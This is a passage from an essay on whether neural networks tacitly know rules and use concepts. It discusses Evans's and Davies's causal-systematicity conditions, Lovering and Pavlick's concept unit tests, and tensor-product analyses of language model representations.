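The definition for names is similar. To tacitly know that a refers to John is to be disposed to judge, for any predicate whose application one tacitly knows, that the predicate followed by a is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Each definition specifies how names and predicates combine, which is presumably why Evans asked for only 20 states although the structured theory has 21 axioms.

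These dispositions do not yet favour the structured theory, because they all concern judgements about whole sentences, which the list describes equally well. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which crediting someone with a disposition means saying that an underlying state in them causes the behaviour. On the list theory, a speaker has a hundred such states, one per sentence. On the structured theory, a speaker has twenty. Two of them help to cause the response to any given sentence, and each is involved in the responses to ten sentences.

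The theories now make different predictions about what happens when something disturbs a state:

| | List theory | Structured theory |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 100 | 21 |
| Internal states | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences affected by disturbing one state | 1 | 10 |
| Sentences affected by disturbing one name state and one predicate state | no such states | 19 |

The last figure is 10 + 10 − 1, because one sentence contains both the name and the predicate. If the state for F fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with F but still understands the other ninety. If the list entry for Fa fails, the speaker still understands Fb.

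The theories also make different predictions about learning. Ten well-chosen sentences (Fa, Gb, Hc and so on) contain every word of the language. A speaker with the twenty states who has worked out from these ten what each word contributes can understand the other ninety, while a speaker with a list understands only the ten. Evans thought that two findings would strongly favour the structured theory: that people come to understand new sentences after meeting the words in other sentences, and that when illness or forgetting leaves them unable to understand one sentence, they tend to lose the others that share its words.

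This is a good reply to Quine's demand for evidence, though Evans chose an easier pair of theories than Quine had. Quine never doubted that speakers have more than a list, and his hard case was a choice between two structured grammars. The same reasoning applies to that choice. Suppose ABD and EBC are sentences too. If speakers have a state for the part AB, disturbing it should affect ABC and ABD but not EBC. If they have a state for BC instead, disturbing it should affect ABC and EBC but not ABD. Where no disturbance and no pattern of learning would ever distinguish two grammars, Quine's doubt stands, and there is no reason to call one of them the grammar that speakers tacitly know.

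Evans thought a finished theory of the brain would settle which states there are. Wright thinks this is backwards, because the facts about learning and loss would determine which theory of the brain to accept. Which comes first matters less for a neural network, because researchers can record every activation and deliberately disturb any of them, without waiting for an illness to do so.

Wright's more serious objection is that causal structure alone gives no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms are about meaning. Suppose the evidence does show that a single state is involved in understanding all ten sentences with F. We could still keep the list of a hundred meanings and add the causal claim that some single state contributes to understanding every sentence that contains F. This would account for the pattern of loss without any axiom about what F applies to.

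One reply is that the list with its added remark predicts that ten sentences will change together, but not what they will change into. Suppose a researcher replaces the state for F with the state for G, where G applies to happy people. If the structured theory is right, the speaker should now take Fa to mean that John is happy and Fb, where b refers to Harry, to mean that Harry is happy. To get that prediction from the list, one has to add that the state contributes baldness to each of the ten meanings, which restates the axiom for F. Wright's complaint does hold against anyone who has found only that ten sentences fail together, since the mechanisms behind them might share a blood supply or, in a computer, a faulty memory chip.

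### Davies's three conditions

Martin Davies turned this idea into a test for neural networks. Budding explains Davies's conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. Given "The Brandenburg Gate is located in", it outputs "Berlin", and given "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", it outputs "Paris".

The first condition, semantic description, is that the network's inputs and outputs have meanings. Davies did not say in detail what gives them meanings, but a language model's input and output words have conventional meanings, which seems to be enough. These meanings also reveal patterns. For instance, many different inputs concern the location of the Eiffel Tower, and all of them should lead to "Paris".

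The second and most important condition is causal systematicity. Davies considered input-output steps that share a pattern of meaning, and looked for "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If one mechanism mediates every step from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", the network is causally systematic relative to that pattern. A network that had memorised each sentence and its answer separately would give the same outputs without being systematic. Evans drew the same contrast using names and predicates instead of paraphrases.

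The third condition requires all inputs that share an element of meaning to also share a physical property that determines how the network processes them. Without such a property, the right inputs could not reach the common mechanism, because a mechanism inside a network can respond only to numbers, not to meaning itself. Davies called this requirement syntactic structure, though it has little to do with ordinary grammar. In the symbolic program about cats, the shared property is the presence of the token CAT.

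The ten-against-one prediction needs a supplement before anyone applies it to a network. Wrecking the whole network would also change all ten sentences with F. The evidence for a state that belongs to F has to include the other ninety sentences, which should stay as they were:

| What the researcher disturbs | Sentences with F that change (of 10) | Other sentences that change (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
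| One entry in a list, for Fa | 1 | 0 |
| A state for F | 10 | 0 |
| A unit that takes part in everything | up to 10 | up to 90 |

If a researcher disturbs a single unit in a network with distributed representations, the result may well match the last row, because each unit helps to represent many things. This would not show that F has no state of its own, since that state might be a pattern across many units. To test for this, the researcher would have to disturb the pattern.

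### Why Davies thought that distributed networks fall short

In 1989 and 1990 Davies argued that networks with distributed representations meet these conditions at best approximately, because of Smolensky's dimension shift. The patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can resemble one another without sharing any one part. If the inputs about coffee share no property, nothing ensures that they all engage one mechanism. Different patterns may set off different processes, in which case there is no causal common factor and no tacit knowledge.

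The argument moves from "no common part" to "no common property", and a small example shows that this step can fail. Let three inputs, each described by three features, all involve coffee: (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). No feature is present in all three, so they have only a family resemblance. Now add a hidden unit that computes

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1).

The unit has the value 1 for each of the three inputs and 0 for any input with a single feature, such as (1, 0, 0). The three inputs do share a physical property, since each has exactly two features present, and the unit's response depends only on that property. If the later layers get their information about coffee only from h, then h is a causal common factor in the strict sense, and switching it off changes what the network does with all three inputs.

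Davies might not have accepted "exactly two features are present" as syntactic structure, because it can't be cut out of the input as the word "coffee" can. But he would then need to explain why a property that determines the processing is not enough, since the role of syntactic structure was to determine the processing. The example shows that distribution does not rule out units like h, but not that trained networks contain them, so one has to examine a network to find out whether it has a common factor.

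The unit might have the values 0.9, 1.1 and 0.7 instead of 1, 1 and 1, and about 0.2 for inputs that have nothing to do with coffee. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), published in the same year as Davies's paper, contrasts two views that bear on such a case. On the standard view, due to Smolensky and nicknamed "Newtonian", a symbolic theory of an ability describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network does not behave as it does because it knows the theory, even tacitly. On the "rogue" view, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the knowledge.

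A theory can approximately fit a network's behaviour whether or not the network has a common mechanism behind that behaviour. A network might be right about coffee 97 per cent of the time because it has a somewhat noisy mechanism for coffee, or because a thousand unrelated mechanisms happen to add up to nearly the right answers. Although the accuracy is the same, only the noisy mechanism counts to some degree as a common factor, because disturbing it would affect most sentences about coffee and few others. It therefore seems better to treat causal systematicity as a matter of degree, and to measure it inside the network rather than infer it from how closely the outputs follow the rule.

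### From rules to concepts

Davies's conditions are about rules, but Evans's language shows fairly easily how they apply to concepts. The axiom for F is a rule because it fixes how to judge any sentence that contains F. The state behind the axiom is used for all and only the ten sentences about baldness, so it plays the same role in the speaker as the concept of baldness plays in the ten thoughts. A concept was defined earlier as a reusable constituent of thoughts, and a causal common factor is the internal state that is reused.

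A network uses a concept tacitly, relative to some range of tasks, if one internal mechanism mediates the steps that involve the concept and no others, and if the inputs that involve the concept share a property that engages this mechanism. The mechanism meets the localisation condition by giving the concept a location, though this may be a pattern spread over many units. The shared property meets the condition of representational consistency, and the mechanism's role in mediating the steps meets the condition of causal use.

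The phrase "relative to some range of tasks" matters because causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern. Budding mostly considers the pattern that connects the different wordings of one fact, so her common factor for the Eiffel Tower covers every way of saying that it is in Paris. She expects that changing the factor for the capital of France would alter all answers about France's capital and leave other countries' capitals alone. But if each of the hundred sentences on Evans's list had five paraphrases, a system with one state per fact would handle all of them correctly. Disturbing one state would change one fact in all five wordings and leave the other ninety-nine unchanged. The system would therefore pass Budding's test for every fact and still have no state for F.

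Evidence of this kind can therefore show that a network tacitly knows that Paris is the capital of France without showing that it tacitly uses the concept of a capital city. If it does use the concept, the same state should contribute to its answers about France, Germany and Japan when the question is about capitals, but not when it is about currencies. Replacing that state with its counterpart for currencies should turn "Paris" into "the euro" and "Tokyo" into "the yen". A network could well have both this shared state and separate states for each country. Any system has to store capitals country by country, because the pairings are arbitrary, but it might still have a single mechanism for recognising that a question is about capitals.

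### Tacit use and having a concept

Meeting all these conditions would not give a network the concept of baldness in the sense in which people have it. Evans had an argument for this, which Wright regards as probably decisive against treating the axioms as things that speakers believe. In Evans's example, a rat has eaten something poisonous, has been sick, and now avoids the food. One might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person who believes this can also avoid the food, but they can instead keep it from their family, give it to their family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or swallow just enough to get out of an unwelcome engagement. What they do depends on what else they believe and want. The rat's state leads only to avoidance, so calling it a belief adds nothing to saying that the rat was sick and is now disposed to avoid the food.

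Like the rat's state, the state for F in Evans's speaker has only one use, which is to help the speaker form beliefs about what sentences with F mean. But a speaker who knows what the whole sentence Fa means can use that knowledge to agree, to lie or to keep quiet.

John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, has nearly as few uses. Wright replied that how the behaviour varies matters more than the number of uses. Someone who knows the plot will do different things with it as their other beliefs and desires change, whereas a speaker would put the axiom for F to the same use whatever they desired.

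So using a concept tacitly requires less than having it. Someone who has the concept of baldness can wonder whether John is bald, hope that he isn't, and infer from his being bald that he doesn't need a comb. Tacit use requires only that a state play the role of the concept in some range of steps, which may be as narrow as interpreting ten sentences. Budding makes a related point about knowledge, that knowing what the capital of France is, in the full sense, requires some concept of France and of a capital.

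The size of the gap varies between systems. A network that only sorts photographs is in the rat's position, because its state for pointy ears can lead only to "cat". A language model may use one state for Paris when it plans a journey, answers a quiz and writes a deliberately false answer for a story. If it does, the state is less like the rat's, because its effects depend on what else the model is processing. Whether the model does use the same state in each case is a further question about common factors, over a wider range of tasks.

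Davies saw a prima facie tension between ordinary talk of concepts and connectionism, the programme of modelling cognition with neural networks. His paper *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* argues from the everyday scheme of thoughts, concepts and inference to the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking works on inner sentences with parts. Connectionism is opposed to that hypothesis. If both claims are right, either connectionism fails as an account of human thinking or people are not thinkers in the sense they suppose. The more modest question of tacit use does not force this choice, because a mechanism can be common to many steps without being a word in an inner sentence.

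### Localising a rule

Nardi Lam, in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (2022), connects the question of how to show that a particular network meets such conditions with explainable AI, which produces explanations of what AI systems do. In Lam's view, each explanation expresses a rule, such as "pointy ears mean cat", and the system has tacit knowledge of that rule, in Chomsky's sense, if researchers can localise it in the system's internals.

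Lam then divides methods of explanation by whether they can establish tacit knowledge. LIME, a widely used method, offers only a statistical argument for its explanations. To explain why a classifier calls a photograph a cat, LIME hides patches of the photograph, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. If hiding the ears changes the output most, LIME gives the ears as the explanation. Other methods study the network's internal structure and look for interpretable components. Lam concludes that only methods like those developed by the researcher Chris Olah can sufficiently establish tacit knowledge. Olah studies what individual parts of a network respond to and how they connect.

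LIME cannot show whether a network has a common state for pointy ears, because it uses only altered inputs and the outputs they produce. Suppose two networks give the same output for every possible image, but one has a single state for pointy ears and the other has a separate mechanism for each breed. With the same choice of patches, LIME must give the same explanation for both. LIME can still separate two rules that ordinary photographs never separate, by hiding the ears and leaving the pupils visible. The accuracy score cannot do this, so LIME gives a better account of which rule fits, in Quine's sense.

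The positive half depends on what localising a rule involves. A rule links a condition to a result. If researchers find a unit that is active whenever the animal has pointy ears, they have located something that correlates with the condition. But the unit might have no influence on the output, in which case finding it would not show that the network contains the rule. To locate the rule, they would have to follow the connections from the unit to "cat" and show that the classification depends on them. Localisation in this sense includes most of causal systematicity, so Lam's criterion is close to Davies's. As Budding observes, Lam does not demonstrate that networks have any tacit knowledge.

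The two criteria can still give different results when a mechanism is spread out. Budding warns that a causal common factor may extend over several layers, and that networks often have layers that do similar work, so that one can stand in for another. Such a mechanism could mediate every step about capitals without having a single location. Davies's condition is the better guide here because it requires only one mechanism, which can be in many places, as the postal service is. But "one mechanism" could be interpreted so broadly that the entire network qualifies, and the only protection against that is the requirement that the mechanism play no part in steps that do not involve the concept.

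### The look-up table objection

The opposite objection to Davies's conditions is that they exclude too much. Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, argues that they counterintuitively group distributed networks with look-up tables. A look-up table for Evans's language implements the list theory. It has a hundred rows, each with a sentence and its meaning, and it answers by finding the right row. No mechanism is common to the ten sentences with F. If Davies is right about distributed networks, they have no such mechanism either, so by his conditions both systems merely conform to the rules.

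A network trained on ninety of the hundred sentences may well interpret the other ten correctly, while a table built from the same ninety has no rows for the other ten and returns nothing. Slight damage to the network may make many of its answers slightly worse, whereas damage to the table removes whole rows and leaves the rest intact. The network has evidently learned something about the language that the table lacks, and a classification that cannot express this difference leaves out what most people wanted to explain.

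In Davies's defence, two things can both lack tacit knowledge and still be very different, just as a stone and a thermostat both lack beliefs. He could add that if a network generalises to the last ten sentences, that is some evidence of a common factor, in line with what Evans said about learning. A network that was shown to generalise, but to have nothing inside it common to the sentences with F, would be a real difficulty for him. However, the example with three coffee patterns suggests that when a network generalises, we should be suspicious of a finding that it has no common factor.

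Schröder's remedy is a modified version of causal systematicity, which he links to the idea that a single categorical base can have multiple dispositions. A categorical base is the underlying structure that gives a thing its dispositions. The structure of copper, for example, makes it conduct both electricity and heat. On a natural reading, this separates the trained network from the table, because the network's weights are one structure that underlies a hundred dispositions to interpret sentences, while the table has a hundred separate structures with one disposition each.

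This remedy may go too far for present purposes. If the same weights underlie all hundred dispositions, they underlie the sentences with G as much as those with F, and nothing in the network corresponds to baldness in particular. Schröder also holds that implicit rules might be psychologically real even if individual rules have no causal effects of their own. If so, a network could in a sense follow the rule for F even though none of its states is specifically responsible for how it uses F. But this would not be tacit use of a concept as defined here, and it would be little help to an engineer who wants to correct how the network uses F without changing how it uses G.

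### Whether nearness can replace identity

Budding accepts Davies's first two conditions and loosens the third, which requires a property that all the inputs share exactly. Since a language model gives inputs with similar meanings similar but not identical representations, she requires only that it map them to nearby regions of the vector space. The embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, learns to do this in training. She calls it a kind of semantic categoriser, and cites studies in which such vectors reflected the similarity of colours and the meanings of words. She argues that nearness serves the same purpose as Davies's shared property because nearby vectors tend to go through the same processing.

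Davies required the shared property to let the network recognise inputs of a given type and to determine how the network processes them. Nearness meets the first requirement tolerably well. However, words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "hot" and "cold" get similar vectors despite being opposites. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate raise the same problem, since both are much-visited monuments in European capitals. A model has to keep such pairs apart while grouping paraphrases together, which requires a threshold for how near is near enough. If A is identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C, but the same does not hold for nearness. A chain of ten paraphrases, each at a distance of 0.1 from the last, can end at a distance of 1 from where it began.

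The second job is harder. If a network's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, then two inputs x and y satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K |x − y|,

where f is the function that the network computes. When x and y are close and K is not too large, the outputs must be close. But the inequality is about outputs, and Davies's condition is about what happens on the way to them. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the difference:

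h₁ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

output = h₁ + h₂

| Input x | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₁ switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two inputs are neighbours and produce identical outputs, but they go through different units. Switching off the first unit changes only one output, which is characteristic of a list. So neighbouring inputs do not necessarily have a common factor.

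Nearness is not necessary for common processing either. The coffee patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) differ in two features and are about 1.4 apart. The pattern (1, 0, 0), which is not a coffee pattern, is only 1 away from each of them. Yet unit h treats the two coffee patterns alike and (1, 0, 0) differently. A later layer could be said to bring the coffee patterns together, and Budding could point out that she means learned representations, not raw inputs. That is fair, but the nearness then results from common processing that has already taken place, and so no longer explains why the processing is common.

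Budding may concede more than she has to in one respect. In the usual design of a language model, the first layer gives a token the same vector in every text, apart from any marking of its position, and context makes a difference only in later layers. Two prompts that contain the token "coffee" therefore share an identical property at the start, much as Davies required. But that property belongs to the word, not to its meaning. The token "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans, and two paraphrases may share no significant words. Even in Evans's language, where each word has exactly one meaning, a network could receive F and a as separate tokens and still treat each of the hundred combinations as a separate case. A shared property at the input helps only if the later layers respond to it in the same way each time.

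Besides nearness, Budding appeals to experiments in which editing one fact in a model also changed its answers to paraphrases, though she admits that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. These experiments test causal systematicity directly. If the evidence from them is good, a common factor exists, and it hardly matters whether the inputs reach it because they are identical, because they are near one another or because they have two features out of three. Nearness cannot make up for poor evidence of this kind. It therefore seems best to treat nearness as a reason to expect a common factor and a hint about where to look for one, and to rely on interventions for proof.

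### Meaning from causal role

Davies required meanings only at the inputs and outputs. A causal common factor may have a meaning of its own, but it need not, and Budding notes that nobody yet knows how many of the common factors in real networks, if any, will turn out to be interpretable. If the conditions are correct, the old difficulty that hidden units have no a priori semantic content does not prevent tacit use, because an inner state can be interpreted after training by what it does.

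Suppose a state takes part in all ten sentences with F and in none of the others, and exchanging it for the state for G turns "John is bald" into "John is happy". Interpreting this state as standing for baldness does more than label it, because the interpretation has consequences that could turn out to be false, for instance about what the exchange would do to an untested sentence.

An interpretation justified in this way can also correct one that a designer gave. The self-driving car's "red light" state also came on for pedestrians, so its causal role is "something to stop for", and the designer's name for it, which is a priori content, is wrong.

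The method derives the meanings of inner states from the meanings of the network's inputs and outputs, but Davies did not explain how the inputs and outputs get their meanings. In a language model, those meanings come from the conventions of the people who write and read the words. On this account, the meaning of an inner state therefore also depends on those people, though less directly than the meaning of CAT does in a symbolic program.

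A state's apparent causal role also depends on how many cases one has examined. A state that helps process every sentence about baldness in a sample of a hundred may do something else in the hundred-and-first, as happened with the logic network whose rule lacked a clause that its training examples never tested. Until that sentence is examined, "bald" and "bald, or mentioned in the hundred-and-first sentence" describe the state equally well, which is a smaller version of the problem with Quine's two grammars.

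Finally, a state's causal role includes both its causes and its effects, and these can support different interpretations of what it means. In the ambulance fitted with the car's concept extractor, pedestrians still activate the "red light" state, but the rest of the system now treats it as something that may be ignored. Its causes suggest that the state stands for a pedestrian or a red light, while its effects suggest that it stands for a red light only. Davies's conditions do not determine which of these the state means, although the question matters most in cases like this, where a pedestrian's safety is at stake.

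## Controlled tests against an explicit symbolic model

Researchers can remove some of the uncertainty about what an inner state means by designing the task themselves. If they build every input from a known list of concepts, they can say exactly what a symbolic program for the task would do, then check whether a trained network resembles that program internally as well as in its answers. They look inside the network because of an earlier argument that networks lack something symbolic programs have.

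### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this connection between abilities systematicity. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book would lack it. Such a person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the rest.

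Thoughts seem to come in families. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind that could think only unrelated thoughts "punctate", and held that no such minds exist, probably not even among animals.

This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts. The thought that John loves the girl then consists of JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL in a certain arrangement, and anyone who has these parts and can rearrange them can also think that the girl loves John. If each thought is a single unstructured state, there is no reason why someone who can think one should be able to think the other.

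Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a compromise in which a network has a separate feature for each combination of a thing and its role, such as "John-agent" for John as the one who loves and "John-patient" for John as the one loved. These features distinguish sentences in which John loves someone from sentences in which someone loves him. But if "John-agent" has no inner structure, it is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has a handle". A network could easily have one of the John features without the other, and it would have no reusable concept of John.

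Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. They thought the symbols would then explain the behaviour, and the network would explain only how the machinery realises the symbols. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular network has constituents that it reuses.

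### Fodor's criteria as four tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, built such an experiment from a later book by Fodor, published in 1998, which sets five conditions for something to count as a concept:

- Concepts act as causes and effects in the mind.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a whole gets its content from its parts.
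- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, in that two people can have the very same concept.

Lovering and Pavlick left out the fourth condition because nobody doubts that networks learn. They wrote one test for the first condition, two for the third, and a single test covering both the second and fifth.

The inputs were synthetic images built from eight atomic concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical, ring), three shapes (oval, rectangle, polygon) and two kinds of outline (clean, fuzzy). Taking one concept of each kind gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with an invented name and 1,000 training images. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. A "blick" differs from a dax only in shape, while a "surp" and a "slup" differ from a dax only in layout. A symbolic program for this task would identify the layout, shape and outline, then look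 up the name.

The researchers compared five networks with this ideal. Three had already been trained. One was a residual network (a common design for image recognition) trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, and the other two came from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. The remaining two networks, a residual network and a small four-layer network, started from random weights and learned only from the images of shapes.

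The tests use four functions. *Encode* turns an image into an activation vector, and *predict* assigns a class name to that vector. *Has_concept* is a probe that checks whether a vector encodes a given atomic concept, and *ablate* removes a concept from the vector.

| Test | Formal requirement | What this means for a dax |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | predict(encode(x)) is the true name of x | The network names it correctly, and answers "blick" if rectangles replace the ovals |
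| Token of a type | has_concept(encode(x), c) is true for every constituent c | A probe that learned "horizontal" from other classes also finds it here |
| Modular | For z = ablate(encode(x), y), has_concept(z, y) is false and has_concept(z, c) is true for every other constituent c | With layout removed, the probes still find "oval" and "clean" but not "horizontal" |
| Causal | predict(ablate(encode(x), c)) is at chance if c is a constituent, and unchanged otherwise | With layout removed, the network confuses it with a surp or a slup, but not with a blick |

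In practice the researchers removed a whole dimension at a time, such as all three layouts. A random guess would then be right one time in three for layout and shape, and one time in two for outline.

### What happened to the dax

For the first test, Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 ways, so that a dax and its matching blick differed only in their shapes. The networks named about 98 per cent of these images correctly. The researchers then made the task harder by associating each class with a colour, which the networks could use as a shortcut, like the watermark on the horse pictures. Even when 99 per cent of the training images in a class had its colour, the pretrained networks were right about 75 per cent of the time on images where the colour no longer helped, whereas guessing would be right 5.6 per cent of the time.

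This test concerns only behaviour. It also compares the networks with an idealised person, since 150 real people who tried the task struggled to tell clean outlines from fuzzy ones. Their majority answer was right 63 per cent of the time.

The second test addresses representational consistency. A layout probe might be trained on daxes, surps and slups, which are all clean ovals, and then be tested on detecting "horizontal" in a blick. If the pattern for "horizontal" changed when the shapes were rectangles, as Smolensky's coffee pattern changed with the container, the probe should fail. Accuracy was above 99 per cent on the classes used in training. On new classes it was around 75 per cent when the probe had seen each concept in only one class, and higher when it had seen the concept in many. So part of the pattern for "horizontal" stays the same across shapes, though a probe needs varied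 examples to separate that part from the rest.

The networks also did well on the third test. After the researchers removed layout, the probes could detect little of it but could still detect shape and outline, with accuracies mostly above the 75 per cent pass mark, which Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge is arbitrary. When the researchers used only one class per concept to learn what to remove, removing one concept sometimes damaged the others.

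All five networks failed the fourth test. With layout removed, the classifier should have been unable to tell a dax from a surp, but its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. The probe could no longer detect "horizontal" in the vector, but the network's answer still depended on the layout.

### Why the causal test failed

To remove a concept, iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to detect it, finds the direction in activation space that the classifier relies on, and sets every vector's component along that direction to zero. One can repeat these steps on the resulting vectors, but Lovering and Pavlick reported their results after a single round.

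A network can pass the third test and fail the fourth. Suppose two activations both record layout, with values (1, 1) for horizontal and (−1, −1) for vertical. The probe relies on the first activation, and the classifier that names the classes relies on the second. Flattening the first gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe can no longer distinguish the two layouts, but the classifier distinguishes them as well as before.

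The method more likely failed because it stopped after one round than because it removes only linear information, meaning information that a weighted sum of the activations can pick out. The classifier that named the classes was also linear, so whatever it relied on after the removal must have been linear information in directions that the first round had left alone. Further rounds did not fix the test, however, because they made the networks worse at every concept, including those that should have survived. Either the concepts share directions in these networks or the method is too imprecise to separate them, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Lovering and Pavlick therefore describe the failure as one of the whole system, including their own tools. They suggest repeating the test with nonlinear edits, and also inside the network, since they had changed only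 the vector that it outputs.

They also suggested that the network might recognise "horizontal", "oval" and "clean" in its early layers, combine them by the final layer into a single state for "dax", and name the class from that state alone. Removing "horizontal" at the final layer would then have no effect on the answer. If so, mistakes in recognising the three concepts should cause mistakes in naming the class. For instance, if three probes are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, about 73 per cent of the classes should be right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

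The researchers trained probes at each layer. In most of the networks, the parts became recognisable before the classes did, and the overall error rates were close to the prediction. But the class predictor was often right about images whose shape the probe got wrong, except at the final layer and possibly in one of the CLIP networks. This mismatch is only weak evidence against a causal link, because where a network cannot yet distinguish ovals from rectangles, both the probe and the predictor may be guessing, and their guesses will often differ.

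These experiments found consistent and fairly separable states for concepts but did not show that the networks used them. They also could not have tested the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about most, in which meaning depends on which part is in which position. A dax is a plain conjunction, and "horizontal and oval" means the same as "oval and horizontal", whereas "John loves the girl" changes meaning if "John" and "the girl" swap places.

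### Tensor products, or how a vector can keep order

If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, it would lose their order. For example, if the vector for cats is (1, 2) and the vector for dogs is (3, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both be (4, 3), leaving the verb aside.

Smolensky proposed a solution, which he developed at length in 1990, called the tensor product representation. It divides a structure into fillers, such as cats and dogs, and roles, such as subject and object, and gives each of them a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which produces a grid. One then adds up the grids for all the pairs. With (1, 1) for subject and (1, −1) for object, the two sentences differ:

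| | First row of the grid | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Dogs as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: "cats chase dogs"** | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs as subject | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Cats as object | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Sum: "dogs chase cats"** | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

Multiplying each row by a role's vector, adding the products and dividing by two recovers that role's filler. For the first sentence, the subject vector gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), or cats. The object vector gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the object is (3, 1), or dogs.

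Every number in the summed grid depends on both words, so no unit represents cats alone and the representation is fully distributed. The pattern that cats contributes differs between the two sentences, but the two patterns share more than a family resemblance, because the same rule generates both from the same vector, (1, 2). This satisfies representational consistency without an identical token like CAT. It also answers the complaint about "John-agent" and "John-patient", which here would share the vector for John.

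### Fitting a formula to a network

Smolensky offered this as a way in which networks could represent structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper of August 2026 on which Smolensky is an author, investigate whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training. Nobody would expect the activations of a trained network to look like the grid above, so the researchers allow the grid to be stretched, rotated and shifted. The representation of an input is then

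W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b do the stretching and shifting. Their method, called DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about what counts as a filler and what counts as a role.
2. Fit the formula. An algorithm adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's own.
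3. Substitute. For new inputs, replace the network's vectors with those from the formula, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
4. Compare. Count how often the network still produces the entire correct output.

The last two steps make this more demanding than a probe, which may find information that the network never uses.

The researchers first tried DISCOVER on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. They trained ten copies of each of four network designs on each task. One role scheme numbered the letters from the left, another from the right, and a "bidirectional" scheme used both positions together. With bidirectional roles, the substitution hardly affected performance. Average accuracy was 0.973 for one combination of design and task and above 0.99 for the other eleven. A "bag of words" scheme, which records the letters but not their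 order, failed throughout.

Several results suggest that the formula could not fit just any network, despite its many adjustable numbers. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse every time than the bidirectional scheme, even though it had 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme had 21. Numbering from the left is a sensible way to describe a list, but it worked badly for networks that reverse lists. The formula also imposes strict constraints. With roles numbered from the left, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ, and an arbitrary network need not obey this. For networks trained to put letters into alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, the bag of words became a reasonably good fit.

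If a network records only positions from the left, the bidirectional formula will still fit it perfectly, because the positions from the right can go unused. A successful substitution therefore shows that the formula contains everything the network needs, but not that the network makes every distinction the formula makes.

### From lists to language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so it isn't obvious which vector represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop, the first position at which the model has seen the whole sentence. For each of seven open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence or list from the full stop's vector. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right, both with the model's own vector and with one calculated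 using the formula.

A decoder that researchers have trained provides little evidence of what the model itself uses. In a second study they therefore worked with GPT-OSS alone and had it produce the answers. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. The researchers replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for every token whose vector varied between prompts. The best role scheme described each token by its function in the task, such as "adjective modifying the object", and treated each token's vector as also carrying information about all earlier tokens. With this scheme the model's accuracy hardly fell, and the largest average loss was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic.

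So far the researchers had replaced whole representations. To test whether the parts matter separately, they subtracted the vector for one filler in its role and added the vector for a different filler in the same role. In the cats and dogs example, if foxes are (2, 0), subtracting cats as subject and adding foxes as subject turns the grid for "cats chase dogs" into the rows (5, −1) and (1, −1). All four numbers change, although the object is still dogs.

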